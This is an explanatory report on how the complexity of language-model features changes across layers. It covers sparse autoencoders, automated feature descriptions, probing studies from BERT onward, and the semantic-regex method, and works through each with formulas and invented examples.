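# Feature complexity across the layers of language models, and what it says about whole models

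## What is a feature, and what would make one complex?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. People design its training procedure, but nobody specifies what it learns, and anyone who looks inside finds long lists of numbers. The field of interpretability tries to make sense of those numbers. Since about 2023, much of the work has split the numbers at some point inside the model into thousands or even millions of separate *features*, then tried to find out what each one stands for. One feature might be active on the name "Robert", and another wherever a writer sounds unsure.

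Language models process text in a sequence of layers. One might guess that early layers hold simple features, such as particular words, and that later layers hold more complex ones. Several groups have taken measurements related to this guess, but the literature uses "complex" in at least four senses and "feature" in more than one, so they haven't all measured the same thing.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

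A model cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a big one. These vectors then pass through the layers. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information from one token's vector to another's. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, then works on each token's vector separately. GPT-3 has 96 such layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

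*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector for each token as a *residual stream*. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Information that an early layer wrote therefore stays available until a later layer deletes it. Only attention moves information between tokens, so a word's vector carries nothing about the neighbouring words before the first layer has run.

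A layer's *depth* is its place in the sequence. To compare models of different sizes, researchers convert it to relative depth, which runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers numbered 0 to 25, so layer 12 has a relative depth of 12/25, or 0.48.

### From neurons to features

Neurons are difficult units to study because many of them are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons, and so its own direction in the space of possible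 activity. This works tolerably well as long as only a few of those things are present at once.

Many researchers now use "feature" for such a direction, but others use it more broadly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things called features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word covers both a component inside the model and the thing in the world that the component represents, so a "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may be a pattern of activity or the bridge itself. Measurements of depth are about the component, meaning a direction in the model's activity that researchers treat as one unit of representation. The distinction matters because a crude component can represent a sophisticated concept. For example, a direction that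 responds only to the word "maybe" is, in a sense, about uncertainty.

To find the directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's vectors out of a few ingredients at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied a typical version to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Given a vector x, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature i:

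fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

So a feature stays at zero unless x lines up well enough with that feature's weights wᵢ (the constant cᵢ shifts the bar). The decoder then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each weighted by its activation, together with a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

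‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activation, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate. Nothing in this objective refers to meaning or to human concepts. The resulting directions often make sense to people, but this is an empirical finding and may not hold for every feature.

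Some newer SAEs enforce sparsity more directly. Those in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) either zero out any activation below a learned threshold or keep only the k largest. Either way, hundreds of features out of tens or hundreds of thousands are active on a token.

The set of features that one SAE learns for one layer is its *dictionary*, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. The experimenter picks the width, often as a multiple of the length of the model's vectors, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude's middle layer, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance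 in the layer's activity, so up to 35% of the variance may have lain outside the features, and studying the features would miss it.

Which features researchers find depends partly on the dictionary's width, the number of features it contains. In the smallest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, a single feature covered base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as plain characters. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This is called *feature splitting*, and Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled basis for preferring the coarse version or the fine one. Splitting complicates any measurement of complexity. The small dictionaries contained features that fired on every instance of one token, such as the letter P at the start of a word, while larger ones replaced these with many P features, each tied to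 a different context. The typical feature therefore changed from a token detector to something that depends on context, even though the model and layer were the same.

The sparsity penalty causes a related problem, *feature absorption*, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains as a way of reducing activation. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. Activating both on "poodle" increases the penalty, so the animal feature may not activate on dogs. Its accurate description would then be "animals, except dogs", which sounds more complex than anything the model needs to have learned.

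### How descriptions get written and scored

Gemma-2-2B with a dictionary of about 16,000 features at each of its 26 layers yields more than 400,000 features, far too many to inspect by hand. *Automated interpretability* gives the job to other language models. The pipeline of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, is representative:

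1. Run the model under study over a large sample of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick some of its *activating examples*, the passages on which it is active. Paulo and colleagues took 40, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked.
3. Show these to an *explainer*, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
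4. Give the description to an *evaluator*, along with passages both with and without the feature, and test whether the evaluator can tell which is which.

The choice of passages in the second step affects the explainer's descriptions. When the explainer saw only the passages with the strongest activations, its descriptions were clear but too narrow. Using passages from the whole range of activation strengths gave better coverage, but the descriptions were sometimes vague.

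The most common test in the fourth step is *detection*. The evaluator reads a whole passage and predicts, yes or no, whether it would activate the feature. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) reports the result as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the evaluator's success rates on passages that activate the feature and passages that don't. Suppose a feature is described as "expressions of uncertainty" and tested on 100 passages of each kind. If the evaluator says yes to 80 of the activating passages and 10 of the others, its success rates are 0.80 and 0.90, and the detection score is 0.85. If the description were so vague that the evaluator said yes to every passage, the score would be (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, no better than chance. If the description were too narrow, such as "the word *perhaps*", the evaluator might say yes to only 30 of the activating passages and none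 of the others, for a score of (0.30 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.65.

Detection gives low scores to descriptions that are much too broad or much too narrow, but it penalizes slightly broad ones less, as Boggust and colleagues note. A "Robert" detector with the label "men's first names" could score quite well if few of the non-activating passages contain other men's names, such as Richard. A companion test, *fuzzing*, checks location more strictly by marking particular tokens and having the evaluator judge whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on long stretches of text, since the explainer is given only 32 tokens at a time. A good score therefore doesn't establish that a feature is as abstract as its label, and a poor score may be due to the 32-token limit.

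### Four meanings of "complex"

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) shows two features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One detects the name "Robert", and the other detects expressions of uncertainty. Almost anyone would call the uncertainty feature more complex, but people could easily give different reasons for saying so.

One reason a feature can be complex is that the model has to do more computation to produce it. The vector for the token "Robert" already identifies the name before any layer has run. Hedging takes more computation to identify because "may" can express doubt, grant permission or name a month, and attention has to bring in information from the neighbouring words to distinguish these uses. Researchers usually study this with *probes*, simple classifiers that they train on the activity of one layer at a time. According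 to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), early probing studies tested whether information such as syntactic categories or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. The information's *decodability* at a layer is how well a probe can extract it there. Probes don't need a dictionary, so they may extract information that no single SAE feature carries.

A second reason is that the uncertainty feature takes more explaining. Paulo and colleagues observe that describing a feature by its inputs means approximating all the computation that leads up to it, so the description is a plausible stand-in for that computation. Boggust and colleagues describe features with *semantic regexes*, which are written in a small formal language, and look at how many components each description has and how abstract those components are. A feature for the word "left" needs one component,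 while a feature for "left" followed by "right", where "left" appears in talk of political affiliation, needs several. Length and abstraction are not quite the same. "Expressions of uncertainty" is short but very abstract, whereas a list of forty misspellings of "Robert" is long but not abstract.

Features also differ in *contextual reach*, or how much of the preceding text influences their activation. Lin and colleagues measure it with feature nonlocality, an entropy in bits. For the "Robert" detector, almost all of the influence comes from one token. The uncertainty feature has a nonlocality of 5.0 bits, the same as if the influence were spread evenly over 32 tokens.

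Finally, *token entropy* measures how varied the vocabulary items that activate a feature are. It is high when the feature's activation is spread evenly over different items and low when a few items account for most of it. The "Robert" detector fires on a single item, while the uncertainty feature presumably fires on many, since English has many ways to hedge.

All four criteria seem to agree for this pair of features, but there are counterexamples to most of the pairings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that fires on a fixed set of nouns and verbs ("birds", "eggs", "tax", "sharing") whatever the surrounding text. It fires in maths problems, where it could be mistaken for a reasoning feature, but also fires strongly on a line about organic eggs in a recipe. This feature responds to a variety of words but has almost no reach.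 The context-specific P features are the opposite, as each fires on a single token but only in the right context. A feature's description can also mislead about its reach. Lin and colleagues give the example of two features that might both be labelled "beauty", although one fires on the word itself and the other on a description of a scene that happens to be beautiful.

A feature can have an intricate description without needing many layers to compute. Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features in a one-layer model, and one of them responds to strings that decode into ordinary readable characters. They established this by running candidate strings through a decoder.

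All four criteria also concern the *input side* of a feature, which is what makes it active. The *output side*, which is what the feature does to later computation and to the model's text, can be quite different. Paulo and colleagues found a feature late in Gemma 2 9B that has no simple interpretation in terms of its inputs but has a very simple effect, since activating it makes the model produce words related to reputation.

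### One feature, one layer, one model

Researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so "features become more complex with depth" is a claim about populations of features, whose averages can change for mundane reasons. It can't mean that a particular feature becomes more complex as it passes through the model.

Imagine a layer whose dictionary has four features, all word detectors with one-component descriptions, so the average number of components is 1. Several layers later, the same four features are still there because nothing has deleted them from the residual stream, and the dictionary also has two new features with four components each. The average is now (4 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 6 = 2, although none of the original features has changed. Real dictionaries do contain simple features that persist into later layers. Boggust and colleagues found features in two different layers of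 Gemma-2-2B that both respond to the exact word "Advertisement", and the "Robert" detector is still present at the model's midpoint.

If a later layer deletes the four word detectors and keeps the two complicated features, the average complexity rises to 4, but the layer has lost information and may no longer be able to distinguish "Robert" from "Richard". A layer can also gain the capacity to represent much more while its average feature stays just as simple. Ten simple yes-or-no features (such as capitalised, plural or first on its line) can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different patterns if they vary independently, and twenty can form more than a million. It therefore helps to measure layers directly as well. Lin and colleagues can do this with contextual reach, which is as easy to compute for the whole residual stream vector as for one feature.

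A model's complexity depends on how features in one layer act on features in the next and eventually on the output. Two models could have identical dictionaries at every layer and still differ in complexity. In one, the "Robert" detector might only raise the probability of a few common surnames. In the other, it might interact with the uncertainty feature and a dozen others to determine whether the model names a suspect in a news story. Scoring each feature separately would give the same results for both models.

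## At which layer does information become readable?

The oldest evidence about depth comes from probes, which use a layer's whole vector rather than individual features. Researchers train a probe at each layer to predict labels that people have given to text, such as each word's part of speech, and plot the probes' accuracy against depth. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) dates the first work of this kind to about 2015.

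Most of the well-known results predate 2025 and come from obsolete models, so they are best read as history, but the view they created is still influential. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an "emergent consensus" that language models analyse syntax first and meaning afterwards, and partially confirms it with its own methods.

### The order of tasks in BERT

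Much of that consensus goes back to *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). BERT is a 2018 Google model that reads a text in both directions at once and learns by filling in missing words. Older language software often labeled parts of speech first, then parsed the grammar, then found names, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions refer to the same thing (*coreference*). Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow a similar order.

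Their method, *edge probing*, puts all these tasks into one format. The probe gets the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. For coreference in "Robert said he might come", it gets the vectors for "Robert" and "he" and predicts whether the two words refer to the same person. It doesn't get the vectors for the other words, so it can use information from those words only if BERT has already moved it into the two vectors. The researchers also kept BERT's weights fixed, since training the probe could otherwise have reorganised the model.

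They summarised each task's position in two ways. In the first, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights s(ℓ), which add up to 1. The task's *centre of gravity* is the average layer under those weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the score of the probe that can use layers 0 to ℓ, minus the score of the probe that can only use layers 0 to ℓ − 1. The *expected layer* averages the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

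expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with ℓ running from 1 to the last layer

Here are some invented scores for a model with four layers:

| Layers available to the probe | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Coreference | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

For parts of speech, the gains are 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 and 0, so the expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01 + 4 × 0) / 0.15 = 1.4. For coreference, it is (1 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.08 + 4 × 0.02) / 0.20 = 2.4. The score at layer 0 doesn't enter the sum, so the expected layer only describes the examples that need context. In BERT, this excludes most part-of-speech tags, since 89% were already correct at layer 0.

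In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech became readable first, followed by constituents (phrases), dependencies (which word depends on which), semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order, but the order held only on average. For example, in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. Somewhere in layers 3 to 7, they switched to labelling it as an organisation, the sports team, after they had identified it as the target of "smoked".

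### Challenges to the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found that expected layer matched the traditional ordering of the eight tasks very closely (r = 0.933), but centre of gravity hardly did (r = 0.319, which could easily be chance with so few tasks). They also doubt that expected layer means much. Suppose a third task in the invented example gained 0.05 at every layer. Its expected layer would be 2.5, later than coreference, although every layer helps it equally. In a model with 24 layers, an evenly spread task would score 12.5. This problem affects BERT because the gains on the most semantic tasks were spread over nearly all the layers, whereas every task made its largest single gain within the first four layers.

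In 2019, Jawahar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Tenney's with ten other tasks, placing surface information (such as sentence length) at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Niu and colleagues re-examined the scores and found that the two surface tasks peaked early, at layers 3 and 4 of 12. The three syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9, but so did four of the five semantic ones. The rank correlation between peak layer and the proposed order was 0.596 for all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. When they repeated the comparison with their own probe and 20 random seeds, the correlations were 0.503 and 0.134.

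The layer at which information seems to become readable also depends on the test sentences. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) sorted examples by *context length*, the number of tokens that the prediction spans. Dependency parsing had an earlier expected layer than name recognition at every length. But when the parsing examples were long (nine tokens or more) and the name examples short (three to five), parsing appeared to come later. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks. So a task may look "deep" more because its test examples span many words than because it is abstract.

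The pipeline view also has support from work that doesn't train a probe. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) tested how well BERT could fill in missing words from each layer and found a similar division between layers. But the layers differed between categories of word, so no single layer is where BERT handles syntax. The early position of surface information therefore looks fairly solid, while the claim that syntax comes before semantics is much weaker.

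### Concept Depth in larger models

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied this question in nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe at every layer to answer yes-or-no questions from nine datasets, which they grouped as factual, emotional and inferential. To rank the datasets by difficulty, they asked three chat models the questions directly and averaged the accuracies.

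| Dataset | Kind of task | Chat models' accuracy | Probes' accuracy by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | Emotional | 0.94 | Jumps, then levels off in the middle layers |
| Cities (is this city in this country?) | Factual | 0.92 | Jumps early, then stays near perfect |
| STSA (film reviews) | Emotional | 0.91 | Jumps, then levels off in the middle layers |
| HateEval (hate speech) | Emotional | 0.76 | Nearly level from the early layers |
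| Counterfact (true or false?) | Factual | 0.71 | Rises slowly, into deeper layers |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | Inferential | 0.70 | Peaks in the middle, rarely reliable above 0.7 |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | Emotional | 0.66 | Jumps, then levels off in the middle layers |
| CommonClaim (common knowledge) | Factual | 0.65 | Level from the early layers |
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | Inferential | 0.59 | Peaks in the middle |

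The study's *jumping point* is the first relative depth at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. Its *converging point* is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. The printed formula defines it as the last layer whose accuracy is within 3% of the previous layer's. On a curve that stays flat, that would be the end of the model. The study reports early converging points for flat curves, so those points presumably come from a different rule. Within a family, larger models tended to converge at earlier relative depths, with exceptions such as Coinflip in the Qwen models.

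Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, but I think their data support a weaker claim. The difficulty ranking doesn't match the three kinds of task. Factual tasks are supposed to be the simplest, but the factual datasets average 0.76 and the emotional ones 0.82. The ranking doesn't match depth either. CommonClaim was harder for the chat models than Counterfact but levelled off early, and the two inferential tasks peaked in the middle layers rather than the last ones.

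The study's reasoning is also partly circular. It calls a dataset easy if probes do well on it in the early or middle layers, and complex if they do well only in later layers or never. If the study classifies datasets this way, it isn't a discovery that the complex ones need more depth. The chat models' accuracies provide an independent check, but accuracy can be low for reasons unrelated to abstraction, such as ambiguous labels.

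In one of the study's side experiments, putting "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each prompt made the accuracy of Gemma-2B's probes level off at a later layer. The reviews were just as positive or negative as before, so the extra depth can't have come from a more complex concept.

### How early can a late feature be decoded?

The studies described so far start from labels that the experimenter chose. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, start from a model's own features instead. They take a feature near the end of the network and ask how early in the network a probe could have predicted its activation.

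Ordinary information theory isn't much help here, because it ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted photograph contains exactly as much information as the original, but it's of little use to anyone without the key. *V-information* only counts what a decoder from some limited family V can recover. For a vector x and a feature z, it is

I(x → z) = H(z) − H(z | x)

where H(z) is the lowest average prediction error (measured as negative log probability) that any decoder in V can achieve without seeing x, and H(z | x) is the lowest it can achieve after seeing x. Fel and colleagues use linear probes for V. They define a feature's complexity K as 1 minus its average V-information over the network's n layers:

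K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(layer ℓ → z)

Suppose a network has four layers. If a probe can extract 0.8 units of information about a feature at every layer, then K = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it can extract the same amount at the last layer but nothing before, K = 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. So a high K means that the feature becomes readable late. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards, but its formula and the rest of its analysis agree.)

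Fel and colleagues applied the measure to 10,000 features of a ResNet50 trained to classify photographs, so their results don't establish anything about language models. The simplest features responded to things like sky, lines and watermarks, and the most complex to structures like whiskers and insect legs. Simple features tended to pass through the network's residual connections to the end with little change, while complex ones developed gradually. Complex features also tended to appear later in training and to matter less to the model's classifications.

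In a language model, the "Robert" detector would presumably have a low K, since the token's vector already identifies the name at layer 0, and the uncertainty feature would have a higher one. K would be closer to a measure of feature complexity than either expected layer or Concept Depth. But it relies on the assumption that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible to decode linearly. If a layer stores the right information in a form that suits later computation but not a linear probe, K will be too high. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption clearly fails early in training. And because they only take features from layers near the end, a feature that exists in the middle layers and then disappears never gets a score.

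### What a successful probe establishes

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task instead of reading the answer from the layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check that defenders of probing still use. A *control task* gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Robert" might be labelled a preposition and "quickly" a noun. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only do well by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

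They tried this on ELMo, another model from 2018. A linear probe and a small neural network labelled parts of speech almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. The network's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

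Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. Any information that a word's identity helps predict could therefore seem to arrive earlier than it does.

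Control tasks have their own problems. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes the control an unnaturally simple memorisation task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that was highly selective according to other tests still scored 74.48% on a control task. A random label depends on the word, and the model's vectors contain the word's identity, so a high control score doesn't have to come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be written down given the vectors, which penalises a complicated probe directly.

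Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether *patching*, or inserting a saved internal state into another run of a model, will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the result. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

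Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't identify the feature that carries the information. A probe for men's first names could succeed by adding up simple word detectors for "Robert", "Richard" and a few hundred others, even if the layer had no general name feature. Its success would show only that the distinction can be decoded from the layer. So information can become easier to decode with depth without the features becoming more complex.

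A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which models were trained on data where a property was the same in every example, and so was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. But he also cites evidence that models' predictions tend to be consistent with properties that are easy to extract. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 open-weight models and found that how well probes could recover syntax did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of grammar.

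## Can complexity be read from a feature's description?

A probe can show that a layer holds certain information, but it doesn't identify the feature that carries it. Another approach is to describe each feature and measure the complexity of the description. A feature whose description needs several conditions is presumably more complex than one described by a single word.

The result depends heavily on the language of the descriptions. Ordinary English is wordy even about simple things. In an example from the conference slides of Boggust and colleagues, the English description of a feature that responds to forms of the verb "cover" in writing about journalism is 20 words long. Counting words would make this feature look complicated, so measuring complexity requires a stricter language.

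### Logical formulas and human labels

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons with logical formulas. They worked mostly with a network that recognises scenes in photographs, using images in which people had labelled the objects, colours and materials. For each neuron, they searched for a combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that was true in the same parts of the images where the neuron was strongly active. One neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

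The score for a formula is *intersection over union*, which is the area where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the area where at least one holds. If a neuron is active on 100 image patches, a formula is true on 150, and the two share 50, the score is 50 / (100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25.

Longer formulas scored better, but this doesn't show that the neurons were complex. Raising the maximum length can never lower the best score, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. Without a penalty for length, the number of terms mostly reflects the limit the researchers set. Some long formulas also combined unrelated things, which Mu and Andreas took as a sign of polysemantic neurons.

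In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) used human annotators to compare the layers of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten units at random from the MLP in each layer and collected the 25 text openings that activated each unit most strongly. The annotators looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a unit's openings, and called a pattern *shallow* if it consisted of repeated words and *semantic* if the openings shared a topic. Shallow patterns dominated roughly the lower half of the model, and semantic ones became much more common in the upper half.

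The same study also ran a check that didn't rely on labels. Deleting the last word of a text weakened the lower units' responses a lot and the upper units' less, as we would expect if the lower units were mostly responding to that word. But the sample was small, at 160 units. Each unit also usually had several patterns, so the labels describe patterns more than whole units.

### A small language for features

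Boggust and colleagues introduced semantic regexes in October 2025. Their method uses a language model in place of the annotators and replaces the two labels with a grammar. The name comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to search text for patterns of characters, but a semantic regex can also refer to meaning. To develop the grammar, the researchers went through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features and their activating examples. They added an element whenever a recurring pattern needed one, until they could describe every feature they had examined.

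The grammar has these elements:

- A *symbol* matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A *lexeme* matches a word or phrase in any of its grammatical forms. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A *field* matches anything in a category of meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".
- A *context* limits a pattern to one subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".
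- A *sequence* is two or more patterns in a row. `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "8 p.m."
- An *alternation*, written with a vertical bar, matches either of two patterns. `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches both words.
- A question mark makes a pattern optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

To measure complexity, Boggust and colleagues count the symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts in a description. Sequence, alternation and the question mark connect these components but don't add to the count. Three descriptions from their slides show how it works:

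1. `[:lexeme run:]` contains one lexeme, so the count is 1. It matches "run", "ran" and "running" anywhere.
2. `@{:context journalism:}[:lexeme cover:]` contains a context and a lexeme, so the count is 2. It matches "covered" in "journalists who covered the story" but not in "she covered the pan".
3. `[:symbol born:] [:field location:] [:field date:]` contains a symbol and two fields, so the count is 3. It matches the sort of phrase that opens a short biography.

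The slides present the "run" feature as simple and the "born" feature as complex, which seems reasonable. But counting components doesn't distinguish the two features from the start of this report. The "Robert" detector would be `[:symbol Robert:]` and the uncertainty feature could be `[:field expressions of uncertainty:]`, so each has one component.

For this reason, Boggust and colleagues also look at which components the descriptions contain. They treat symbols as the most specific and fields as the most abstract, with lexemes in between. This separates "Robert" from the uncertainty feature, but it's still coarse because a field can be almost anything. One example in their prompt, `[:field human rights legislation:]`, covers passages about extradition, asylum and the protection of workers, yet it counts the same as `[:field color:]`.

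### What happened to the descriptions with depth

For the depth experiment, Boggust and colleagues took 1,000 features per layer from each of three sets of dictionaries. One set, from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small, had 24,576 features per layer. The other two, from Gemma-2-2B, had about 16,000 and 65,000.

The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each feature, it received the ten passages with the strongest activations, each up to 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. Its instructions were to look at the marked tokens first, describe them precisely with as few components as possible, and add a context only if all the passages shared a topic that the rest of the description didn't already imply.

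The average number of components rose steadily across the layers. Early layers had more descriptions with just one symbol, lexeme or field, while later layers had more combinations, especially sequences and alternations. Lexemes became less common and fields more common. Boggust and colleagues conclude that features become more complex with depth, which they note agrees with earlier studies, including those of Tenney and Jin. Those studies measured decodability, however, so their results match the direction of the trend but don't confirm the component count.

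Boggust and colleagues plotted these trends as curves but didn't print the values for each layer, so readers can only estimate the size of the rise from the plots. The project page lists 25,990 semantic regexes for the smaller Gemma dictionaries, almost 1,000 for each of 26 layers, but its summary figures are averages over all the layers. Apple's *Semantic Regex*, the study's code package, generates descriptions for features a user supplies and includes no results by layer.

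The average component count and the share of components that are fields both rose in later layers, which is useful to know because either can rise while the other stays flat. If an early layer had ten features, each described by one symbol, its average count would be 1 and none of its components would be fields. If a later layer had ten features that each responded to one broad category, every component would be a field but the average count would still be 1. If those ten features each fired on three particular words instead, the average count would be 3 but there would still be no fields. Since both measures rose in the published results, the later descriptions have more parts, and a larger share of those parts are categories of meaning.

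### How accurate are the descriptions?

A component count is only informative if the descriptions are right. Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer and compared semantic regexes with two established ways of writing descriptions in English. *Max-acts*, which follows the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, shows the explainer 20 passages with the active tokens marked. *Token-act-pair*, an older method from OpenAI, shows it five passages with a number for every token's activation. GPT-4o-mini was both explainer and evaluator throughout. These are the mean scores for Gemma-2-2B with the smaller dictionaries:

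| Test | What a high score means | Semantic regex | Max-acts | Token-act-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Text written to fit the description activates the feature | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Detection | The evaluator can tell which passages activate the feature | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | The evaluator can tell whether the right tokens are marked | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | Passages that fit the description better have stronger activations | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
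| Purity | Activating passages rank above random ones | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | Amplifying the feature makes the model write text that fits the description | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The study's claim that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language holds for clarity, where they matched max-acts in all three sets of dictionaries and were well ahead of token-act-pair. On the other five tests, their mean was below that of max-acts in all three sets. The gap was widest for purity in both sets of Gemma dictionaries (0.59 against 0.75 with the larger dictionaries) and for faithfulness in GPT-2 (0.37 against 0.52), where purity had the next widest gap (0.66 against 0.78).

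The formal claim rests on tests of *non-inferiority*, which check whether one method is worse than another by more than a set margin. Semantic regexes passed five of the 18 comparisons (six tests on each of three sets of dictionaries): clarity in all three sets, detection in GPT-2, and responsiveness with the larger Gemma dictionaries. A fairer summary is that semantic regexes are somewhat less accurate than the better of the two English methods and about as accurate as the other.

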